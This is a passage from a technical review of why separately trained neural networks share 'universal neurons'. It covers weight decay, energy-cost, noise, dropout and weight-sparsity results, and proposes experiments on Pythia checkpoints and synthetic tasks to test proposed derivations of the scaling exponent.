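In the second stage, weight decay shrinks the neurons. The kernel weakens roughly as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, so the remaining error and the pull on each neuron's direction both grow as $e^{2\lambda t}$. With $\lambda=0.001$, the pull grows about sevenfold in 1,000 units of time. The theorem covers only the early part of this stage, when weight decay still dominates the changes in the weights.

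In the third stage, the neurons' sizes settle. By then $|a|$ and $r$ are nearly equal, and for a neuron with positive $a$ the size $A=ar$ follows

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-2A(\lambda+2q).$$

The neuron can keep its size only where $q$ reaches $-\lambda/2$. Neurons near the same minimum of $q$ turn towards it, and the angles between them shrink exponentially. If $q$ equals $-\lambda/2$ at that minimum, the angles shrink at a rate of about $\lambda$, so halving the weight decay would double the time they take to shrink by a given factor.

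In the main experiment, a network of 200 neurons fitted four points from a target made of two ReLU neurons. The training error was low within a few hundred steps, but the neurons were still dispersed at step 16,000 and formed tight groups only later. Without weight decay, the network also fitted the points quickly, but its neurons did not form tight groups. Xu and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer with and without weight decay. With weight decay, the rows of the query and key matrices in the first attention layer aligned, but these rows are not MLP neurons.

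These experiments show neurons aligning within a network but don't compare networks trained from different seeds. The theorem for the first stage gives a reason to expect some agreement between seeds. In a very wide network, the kernel is nearly the same for every seed, so the remaining errors and the function $q$ are too. Different seeds should therefore begin the second stage with the same candidate directions. But the minima of $q$ move during that stage, and the theory doesn't establish that they move to the same places in every network.

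The directions also need not be single features. On targets made of three ReLU neurons, the networks converged to more directions than the target contained.

Weight decay doesn't limit the number of copies either. A neuron with $a=r$ has a penalty of $\lambda A$, and ten copies, each a tenth of its size, have the same total penalty. Neurons can settle on at most $4n$ directions at any width. As in early alignment from small weights, the number of neurons on shared directions could therefore grow in proportion to width. Weight decay makes condensation possible from more realistic starting weights, but doesn't by itself give a sublinear law.

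### Non-negative activity with an energy cost

In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) require each neuron's activity to be zero or positive, like firing rates in the brain, and penalise activity for the energy it uses. They prove that under these conditions, in the most energy-efficient linear representation of independent factors, each neuron responds to at most one factor. A factor is a quantity that varies in the data, such as an object's colour or position.

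Take two independent factors $x_1$ and $x_2$, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The following pairs of neurons carry the same information and have the same total variance:

| | First neuron | Second neuron | Total mean squared activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $x_1+1$ | $x_2+1$ | 2.67 |
| Mixed | $0.8x_1-0.6x_2+1.4$ | $0.6x_1+0.8x_2+1.4$ | 4.59 |

Apart from the added constants, the mixed pair is a rotation of the separate pair. Because the factors are independent, both can make their most negative contributions to a mixed neuron at the same time, so that neuron needs a larger constant to stay non-negative. If activity could be negative, the constants could be zero, and both pairs would have a mean squared activity of 0.67. The energy penalty can therefore select an axis only when combined with the non-negativity constraint.

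A second theorem covers networks that receive only a mixture of the factors as input. Its original statement was too general, and the corrected version requires, among other things, that the neurons be linear functions of the factors.

To test the idea, Whittington and colleagues trained networks with one linear hidden layer on mixtures of six factors. They added three penalties to the loss:

$$\beta_1\sum_i\max(-z_i,0)+\beta_2\sum_i z_i^2+\beta_3\sum W^2,$$

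where $z_i$ is a neuron's activity and the last sum covers the weights. The weight penalty stops the network from evading the activity penalty by shrinking its activity and enlarging its weights to compensate. The neurons became selective only when all the penalties were present. Sparsity constraints did not have this effect.

In networks with five hidden layers of ReLU neurons, every layer became selective when the inputs were linear mixtures of the factors, but only the later layers did when the inputs were cubed mixtures. The theory applies most directly to the last hidden layer, because the output is a linear function of it.

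These experiments measured selectivity within each network. At the optimum in the theorem, neurons in different networks would also respond to the same factors, but possibly with opposite signs. For the factors in the table, $1+x_1$ and $1-x_1$ use the same energy but have a correlation of −1. A rare feature removes this ambiguity. If it is present on 1% of inputs, a neuron that turns on when it is present has a mean squared activity of 0.01, compared with 0.99 for one that turns on when it is absent.

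The theory doesn't determine how many neurons each factor gets. Four copies of a neuron, each with half the activity, use the same energy as the original. Whittington and colleagues suggest that training may favour fewer neurons per factor because fewer weights then have to align, but their theorems don't model the training process.

### When mixing is cheaper

Real features are rarely independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, derive a necessary and sufficient condition for the optimum to keep factors separate in a linear model. Consider a mixed neuron $x_1+x_2+b$ and two separate ones, $x_1+b_1$ and $x_2+b_2$. If the factors are uncorrelated and have mean zero, the mixed neuron uses less energy when

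$$b^2<b_1^2+b_2^2.$$

Each constant must be just large enough to prevent negative activity. Suppose each factor has a minimum of −1, so separate neurons need $b_1=b_2=1$. If both factors sometimes reach −1 together, a mixed neuron needs $b=2$, and separate neurons have a lower penalty because $1^2+1^2=2$ is less than $2^2=4$. If the sum of the factors never falls below −1.2 in the data, $b=1.2$ is enough, and the mixed neuron has a lower penalty because $1.2^2=1.44$ is less than 2.

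The outcome therefore depends heavily on which extreme values occur together. In one of Dorrell and colleagues' tests, removing a single data point changed the best representation from separate to mixed. They found a similar pattern in ReLU networks with penalties on activity and weights. These networks received images with one bright pixel and had to output the pixel's region and its position within it. Removing combinations of extreme values from the data made neurons mix region and position, while removing the diagonal combinations did not. Adding correlations while keeping the extremes had less effect.

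The same energy comparison suggests that the pressure to separate rare features is weak. If two on/off features each occur independently on 1% of inputs, separate neurons have a total mean squared activity of 0.02. A single neuron that adds them has 0.0202, only 1% more. If the features never occur together, the two totals are equal. The energy penalty would therefore do little to separate a JavaScript feature from a medical one, even though a neuron that mixed them would look clearly polysemantic.

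When features overlap, a penalty on activity can even favour a different division of features among neurons. Suppose that 12% of tokens are code and 2% are JavaScript. One neuron for all code and one for JavaScript have a total mean squared activity of 0.14. If the first neuron responds only to code that isn't JavaScript, the total falls to 0.12. Under Dorrell and colleagues' condition, this second arrangement counts as mixing because the first neuron depends on both features, though a person would probably call both neurons selective. A derivation that predicts "one neuron per feature" therefore has to specify which features it covers.

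In ordinary networks, ReLU and weight decay supply two of the ingredients, but nothing corresponds as directly to the activity penalty. These results alone therefore don't explain universal neurons in networks trained without that penalty.

### Noise, activation penalties and dropout

Noise can make activity sparse without an explicit penalty. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, added random noise to images and trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons to reconstruct the clean originals. If noise changes neuron $j$'s activation by $\eta_j$, it changes output $i$ by $\xi_i=\sum_j W_{ij}\eta_j$, where $W_{ij}$ is an output weight. The expected squared error for that output is then

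$$r_i^2-2r_i\,\mathbb{E}[\xi_i]+\mathbb{E}[\xi_i^2],$$

where $r_i$ is the error without noise. The noise terms are small if neurons are usually off and, when they turn on, do so by a wide margin. For example, let the noise reaching a neuron have standard deviation $s$. If the neuron's input is $2s$ above the ReLU threshold, the mean squared change in its activation is $0.96s^2$. At the threshold it is $0.5s^2$, and at $2s$ below the threshold only $0.006s^2$.

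The noise also discourages similar input weights in neurons that are active together, because these neurons receive nearly the same noise and their errors add up in the output. This is avoided when the neurons specialise in different parts of the data.

As predicted, more noise led to sparser activity. Some neurons also developed filters for edges or small spots, like those in the visual system, although Bricken and colleagues compared them only by eye. They then trained small GPT-2 models with noise before each MLP layer and removed the noise after 200,000 steps. At one noise level, the share of active neurons fell from 17% to 6% in the first layer, from 18% to 2% in the second and from 30% to 13% in the third, and activity stayed sparse without the noise.

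Bricken and colleagues suggest that noise might reduce polysemanticity, but these measurements show only that the language models became sparser. The optimiser also affected the outcome. Plain SGD with a low learning rate and large batches left about half the neurons active on one image dataset, despite the noise.

A penalty on the sum of absolute activations can produce a less useful kind of sparsity. In Bricken and colleagues' comparison, it left most neurons dead (no input activated them), so the result resembled a smaller network with dense activity. Noise did not initially kill neurons in the single-layer networks, but continued training with Adam eventually did. Studies that count universal neurons after such an intervention should therefore also report how many neurons remain in use.

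Dropout is another kind of noise, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero at each training step. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and Xu, in which dropout caused condensation even from large initial weights. A short calculation suggests a reason. Suppose that training drops each neuron with probability one half and doubles the rest. If neuron $j$ normally contributes $c_j$ to an output, dropout adds

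$$\sum_j c_j^2$$

to the expected squared error. A single neuron that contributes 1 adds 1 to the error, while ten copies that contribute 0.1 each add only 0.1. Dropout therefore favours copies, because each copy fails independently. Noise in the input gives no such advantage, since copies receive the same noise. The two methods could change the number of universal neurons in opposite ways, even if the networks had the same features in common.

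### Sparse weights

Another approach restricts the connections between neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train transformers in which most weights are zero. The number of nonzero weights a computation needs depends on the choice of axes. For example, two neurons that each read one coordinate of the hidden state need two nonzero weights in total, but if the hidden state rotates by 45 degrees, they need four to compute the same thing. Sparse weights can therefore single out the axes of the hidden state, as an activation function does for an MLP layer.

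Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models with similar loss. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as possible while keeping it able to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. Removing only the circuit from the full network severely impaired performance on the task, so the network depended on it. Greater weight sparsity also made hidden-state activity sparser.

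*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights have an interpretable role on their own, far more than in dense models. Both results are about how interpretable a single model is. They don't show whether two sparse models trained from different seeds would have the same neurons, since each could implement the same task with a different small circuit.

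### DINOv3's constraint on intermediate representations

A training objective can also act directly on a network's intermediate representations. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this is why DINOv3 is an exception to the scaling law. Its training keeps some statistics of these representations close to their earlier values. DINOv2, which lacks these constraints, follows the law.

However, Dravid and colleagues did not train the same model with and without the constraints, so another difference between the families could be responsible.

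The effect of such a constraint would depend on which statistics it preserves. Suppose it preserves the similarities between image patches. If each row of a matrix $X$ represents one patch, these similarities are the entries of $XX^\top$. Applying a rotation $Q$ gives

$$(XQ)(XQ)^\top=XX^\top,$$

so the constraint would not favour any axes. A constraint on the variance of each coordinate would depend on them directly.

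The constraint's effect also depends on its target. Requiring each network to match its own earlier state could preserve differences that came from the networks' random starts, while requiring two networks to match the same target would make them more alike. A derivation that includes the constraint would have to predict which effect dominates and whether that changes with model size.

### Selectivity, agreement and performance

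Apart from the DINOv3 comparison, these results describe changes within networks and don't count matches between them. Greater selectivity does not guarantee more matches. In modular addition, for example, weight decay can leave each neuron with a single frequency, but two such neurons have zero correlation if their frequencies differ.

The size of the effect depends on whether networks isolate the same features. Suppose that 1,000 features are equally useful and each network gives 100 of them their own neurons. If each network's choice is random, two networks share about 10. If a penalty doubles the number of isolated features to 200, they share about 40, four times as many. But if features differ in importance and all networks isolate them in the same order, the number shared only doubles, from 100 to 200. A penalty that changed which features each network isolated, but not how many, could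 reduce the number of matches.

The interventions also differ in their effects on performance:

| Intervention | Main change observed | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Neurons condense | Higher accuracy on unseen combinations in the transformer test, but a slight bias in the functions that small networks learned |
| Non-negativity and energy costs | Neurons become selective | Reconstruction stayed accurate on an image benchmark |
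| Input noise, later removed | Activity becomes sparse | No significant loss in small GPT-2 models except at the highest noise level, but AlexNet's validation accuracy fell from 82% to about 62% |
| Sparse weights | Circuits become smaller | The models retain only "some language modeling capability" |

The last entry quotes *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. The 16-fold difference in circuit size comes from models with similar loss, so it doesn't show how much extra size or training the sparse models needed to reach that loss. A test of universality needs to compare models at equal loss, to show whether the intervention changes how networks organise what they have learned, and at equal training compute, to show how much the intervention raises the loss.

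One could also make agreement between networks part of the training objective. Dravid and colleagues only measure universality and don't train for it. The weight-sparse work includes a related method that trains a sparse model together with an existing dense one. Linear maps, called bridges, translate between the two models' layers, and training requires any mixture of sparse and dense layers to predict text well. This rewards agreement between the two models, but only up to a linear map, so single neurons don't have to match.

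If two networks were trained together and rewarded for matches between single neurons, they could increase the reward by computing the same arbitrary mixture of features, or by making many copies of one easy feature. A match would then no longer be evidence that the data and ordinary training had produced the same neuron in both networks. Testing whether the objective had produced neurons that recur more generally would require comparing them with those of a third network, trained separately and without the reward.

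## How to test a proposed derivation

A derivation can give the right exponent for the wrong reason. Several unrelated calculations already come close to the measured range of 0.5 to 0.7, so distinguishing an explanation from a coincidence requires testing the derivation's other predictions. The tests below start with those that take the least work, so that researchers can find errors before training a network.

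### Check where the inputs come from

The first step is to list every quantity that affects the predicted count and the source of its value. For a derivation from gradient descent, the list usually includes the feature spectrum, the optimiser, the initial weights, the learning rate, the weight decay, the number of steps, and the network's width and depth. These values must not come from counts of universal neurons.

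The capacity-allocation model doesn't yet pass this check, because its exponent is $1/\beta$ and Dravid and colleagues fitted $\beta$ to the neuron counts. They could have fitted any exponent below one in the same way. A derivation from training would have the same problem if it assumed that the number of features grows as $N^{1.1}$ because that value fits.

The list should also fix the matching rule and the measure of size. Changing either after seeing the results is another way of fitting.

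### Estimate the feature spectrum separately

The estimate of $\beta$ has to be precise. If the true value is 1.6, an error of up to 0.2 in either direction gives a predicted exponent between 0.56 and 0.71, which covers most of the measured range. Predicting the exponent to within 0.02 requires knowing $\beta$ to within about 0.05.

Token frequencies are the easiest to measure, but they are only a rough guide to importance. Using the same counts for both a token's rank and its frequency also makes the curve look smoother than it should, because a token that happens to be overcounted moves up the ranking. Ranking tokens on one half of the text and measuring their frequency on the other half avoids this.

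Grouping tokens by their gradients, as Michaud and colleagues did, gets closer to the skills a network uses, but their uncertainty of 0.2 or more is too large for this purpose. They also grouped only 10,000 tokens, so a skill that matters for one token in 100,000 would probably not appear.

One could measure importance more directly by removing each direction of a sparse dictionary in turn and recording the rise in average loss, which reflects both frequency and usefulness. But a dictionary misses rare features, and it may split common ones into finer parts. If it splits the feature at rank $r$ into equal parts whose number is proportional to $r^{-0.2}$, a true $\beta$ of 1.6 would be measured as 1.75, and the predicted exponent would fall from 0.63 to 0.57.

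The dictionary could also make the test circular, because it finds a feature more easily if the network represents it cleanly. Using the hidden states of a different, larger model would reduce this problem. Each method has its own bias, so a tester should use at least two methods and compute the prediction over the full range of $\beta$ they give.

### Train networks on a task with a known spectrum

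In a synthetic task, the experimenter sets the spectrum. Each input could be a compressed encoding of a few graded features from a large set, and a network with a hidden layer of $N$ neurons would have to recover their values. Weighting the errors on feature $r$ by $r^{-\beta}$ would set that feature's importance. Unlike the artificial neurons in Dravid and colleagues' simulation, the neurons in these networks would have to get their isolation scores through training.

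The experiment needs pairs of networks with different seeds and independent samples of data, over a grid of widths and values of $\beta$. With $\kappa=1$ and $\tau=3$, as in the earlier worked case, the allocation model's full budget equation predicts these numbers of universal neurons:

| $\beta$ | 1,024 neurons | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 | Exponent over this range | $1/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
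| 1.25 | 41 | 67 | 111 | 186 | 314 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 45 | 69 | 108 | 170 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 17 | 23 | 33 | 46 | 65 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

At low $\beta$, the exponent over this range is below $1/\beta$ because the smaller terms in the budget equation are not negligible. The absolute counts depend on $\kappa$ and $\tau$, so the ratios of counts at different widths are the better test.

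Varying $\beta$ as well as width makes the test demanding. A mechanism whose count always grows in proportion to width would give an exponent of 1 in every row. One that happened to give 0.5 for a single spectrum would match only one row.

Small counts are noisy. If they vary like counts of independent events, a count predicted to be 17 will typically be off by about 4, or 25%. An error of that size in the smallest network's count alone would change the fitted exponent by about 0.06. Averaging the count over ten independent pairs reduces the error to about 8%.

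Because the features are known, one can also measure each feature's isolation score directly. For $\beta=2$ and 16,384 neurons, the allocation model predicts scores of about 16,600 at rank 1, 165 at rank 10 and 3 at rank 64. If a network's scores levelled off at 100, that would contradict the proposed mechanism even if the network's count matched the prediction.

This experiment can mislead in several ways:

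- **The loss.** The table assumes a loss based on the likelihood of a Gaussian feature. Squared error leads to a different law, so the prediction must match the loss in use.
- **Unused neurons.** Without a minimum correlation, a layer of 16,384 neurons could produce about 8,000 chance matches, which would hide the 65 real ones.
- **A built-in answer.** If a teacher network with one neuron per feature generates the targets, the task itself favours single neurons. Removing the activation function and training with plain gradient descent provides a control. The hidden layers can then rotate freely, so clean matches should disappear.

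### Count matches on public checkpoints

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, describe the most useful public models for this purpose. The suite has eight sizes, and every size saw about 300 billion tokens in the same order. The neuron counts below follow from the architecture, since each layer has four times as many neurons as the hidden state has coordinates:

| Model | Layers | Hidden-state width | MLP neurons | Peak learning rate (×10⁻⁴) |
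|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 12,288 | 10.0 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 36,864 | 6.0 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 98,304 | 3.0 |
| 1.0B | 16 | 2,048 | 131,072 | 3.0 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 196,608 | 2.0 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 327,680 | 1.6 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 524,288 | 1.2 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 737,280 | 1.2 |

Width, depth and learning rate all change across the suite, but comparing some neighbouring sizes helps to separate them. From 410M to 1.0B, the learning rate stays the same and the width doubles, while the number of neurons rises by only a third. A count of universal neurons that grows as $N^{0.6}$ should therefore rise by 19%, while one proportional to width should double. From 1.0B to 1.4B, the width stays the same and the number of neurons rises by half, so the first count should rise by 28% and the second should not change. This second comparison is weaker because the learning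 rate also changes.

Counting universal neurons requires two networks of each size. The PolyPythias of van der Wal and colleagues provide ten seeds at each size from 14M to 410M. Ten seeds make 45 pairs, but only five pairs can be formed without reusing a run. At 410M, it would be safer to leave out seeds 3 and 4, whose loss spiked during training. Among other collections, the MultiBERTs have 25 seeds but only one size, and a set of ten Llama-2-7B runs with different seeds isn't public.

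Above 410M parameters, the only model in the suite to pair each one with is a second copy, which Biderman and colleagues trained on data with near-duplicates removed. Before pairing the two copies, one should check whether their weights were the same at step 0, since neurons could match for that reason alone. The deduplicated data contain only 207 billion tokens, so the copies trained on them begin a second pass at about step 98,700.

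**Separating seed from data.** According to van der Wal and colleagues, each PolyPythia seed changes both the initial weights and the composition of the batches, although Trott describes the seeds as having the same data order. They also released six runs at 160M, three that change only the data order and three that change only the initial weights. If pairs with the same data order had more matches than ordinary pairs, part of the agreement would come from seeing the same examples at the same time.

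However, all of these models were trained on the Pile. Biderman and colleagues list OPT among the models that used it, and Dravid and colleagues measured activations on Pile text. Matches between Pythia and OPT could therefore reflect peculiarities of that dataset. A stricter test would use models trained on other data and measure their activations on text from outside the Pile.

**Choosing steps.** Each Pythia run has checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. This covers the earliest steps well, but there are only four checkpoints from step 256 to step 2,000, when models trained from different seeds start to differ more in their predictions. Because the code and data order are public, one could repeat the first 2,000 steps and save more checkpoints. A full run at 160M took 1,030 GPU-hours, so repeating these steps would take about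 14. The repeat should keep the original learning rate schedule.

Matching is feasible at this size. Dravid and colleagues needed about 4 GPU-hours to match a pair of models with around 100 million parameters, so matching twenty checkpoints for each of five pairs would take about 400 GPU-hours.

Checkpoints also let one vary the token budget. Van der Wal and colleagues cite 8.2 billion tokens as optimal under the Chinchilla scaling law, which is 20 tokens per parameter for the 410M model. At that ratio, one would compare step 4,000 of the 410M model with step 13,000 of the 1.4B model and step 114,000 of the 12B model. If training time limits the count, the exponent should be higher in this comparison than at the end of training. The comparison is imperfect because the learning rate is still falling at intermediate checkpoints.

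**Varying the minimum correlation.** This test needs no training at all. Substituting the allocation model's correlation, $\rho=s/(1+s)$, into its formula for the count gives

$$\text{matches above } \rho = r_0\,(1-\rho)^{1/\beta}.$$

The exponent that determines how the count grows with size should therefore also determine how it falls as the minimum rises. If $\beta$ is between 1.4 and 2, raising the minimum from 0.6 to 0.8 should remove 29% to 39% of the matches.

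Existing data suggest a much steeper fall. In the last GPT-2 checkpoint that Nandan and colleagues examined, raising the cut-off for excess correlation from 0.4 to 0.6 removed 79% of the universal neurons. If the random baseline were 0.2 for every neuron, these cut-offs would correspond to correlations of 0.6 and 0.8. The comparison is rough because baselines vary and the two counting rules differ, but it suggests that very clean neurons are rarer than the optimal allocation implies. The comparison would be easy to repeat with mutual matches.

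**Telling a power law from another curve.** The earlier alternative, a count proportional to $(\ln N)^{7.5}$, differs from the best power-law fit on logarithmic axes by at most about 5% at six evenly spaced sizes between 40 thousand and 2 million neurons. Distinguishing the two requires counts with errors well below 5%, or a wider range of sizes. The PolyPythias from 70M to 410M cover only an eightfold range of neurons, so they are better for studying timing and variation between seeds than for identifying the curve. A derivation should also predict the count at the largest size before anyone measures it, using a constant fitted only to smaller models.

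### Change the training and predict the result

Observing trained models can't show which part of training produces the matches. For that, one has to change a setting and write down beforehand which way the count should move, and by how much. These are the predictions of three accounts, taking $\beta=1.6$ where a spectrum is needed:

| Change | Optimal allocation | Quantisation model when training time is the limit | Early alignment |
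|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many neurons | 1.5 times as many matches | No change | Twice as many |
| Twice as many training steps | No change | 1.5 times as many | No change once neurons have aligned |
| Twice the share of a rare domain | 1.5 times as many for that domain | 1.5 times as many for that domain | No general prediction |
| Much larger initial weights | No change | No change | Fewer |

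The row for rare data is a particularly sharp test of the allocation model, in which a feature's isolation depends on its importance multiplied by the size of the network. Doubling the share of JavaScript in the data should therefore increase the number of universal JavaScript neurons by the same factor as doubling the size of the network, whatever the value of $\beta$. In the quantisation model, doubling that share should have the same effect as doubling the training time.

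The data can be changed without training from scratch. In an experiment on gender bias, Biderman and colleagues changed pronouns in only the last 7% or 21% of training. Retraining the last 21% of a 160M-parameter network would take about 220 GPU-hours. But doubling a domain's share of the data for that period raises the total number of examples from that domain by only 21%. The quantisation model then predicts about 13% more neurons for the domain, compared with 54% if the share were doubled throughout training.

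Replacing Adam with SGD and momentum should reduce the number of universal neurons if Adam aligns features with neurons, but should change it little if the activation function is enough to align them. If neurons condense late in training, removing weight decay should also reduce the number, and the reduction should be greater when the initial weights are large.

Comparing the earlier and final versions of the Pythia suite could test the role of gradient noise without training new models. In the earlier version, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models were trained with batches of 4 million tokens, twice as many as in the final version. Larger batches make gradients less noisy, so a theory in which gradient noise selects the representation should predict a difference between the versions. Other training details also changed, so this comparison can only supplement, not replace, a more careful experiment.

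Any of these changes can also affect how well the network learns and how many neurons it uses. As with regularisers, the comparison should therefore include networks with equal loss, and a report should give the numbers of active neurons and distinct matched features alongside the count of universal neurons.

Small models may also fail to show an effect that exists in larger ones. Biderman and colleagues found that, after step 65,000, accuracy on some tasks began to depend on how often relevant terms occurred in the data, but mainly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. If doubling the share of a rare domain had no effect in a model with 160 million parameters, one would need to repeat the experiment with a larger model before rejecting a theory that predicts an effect.
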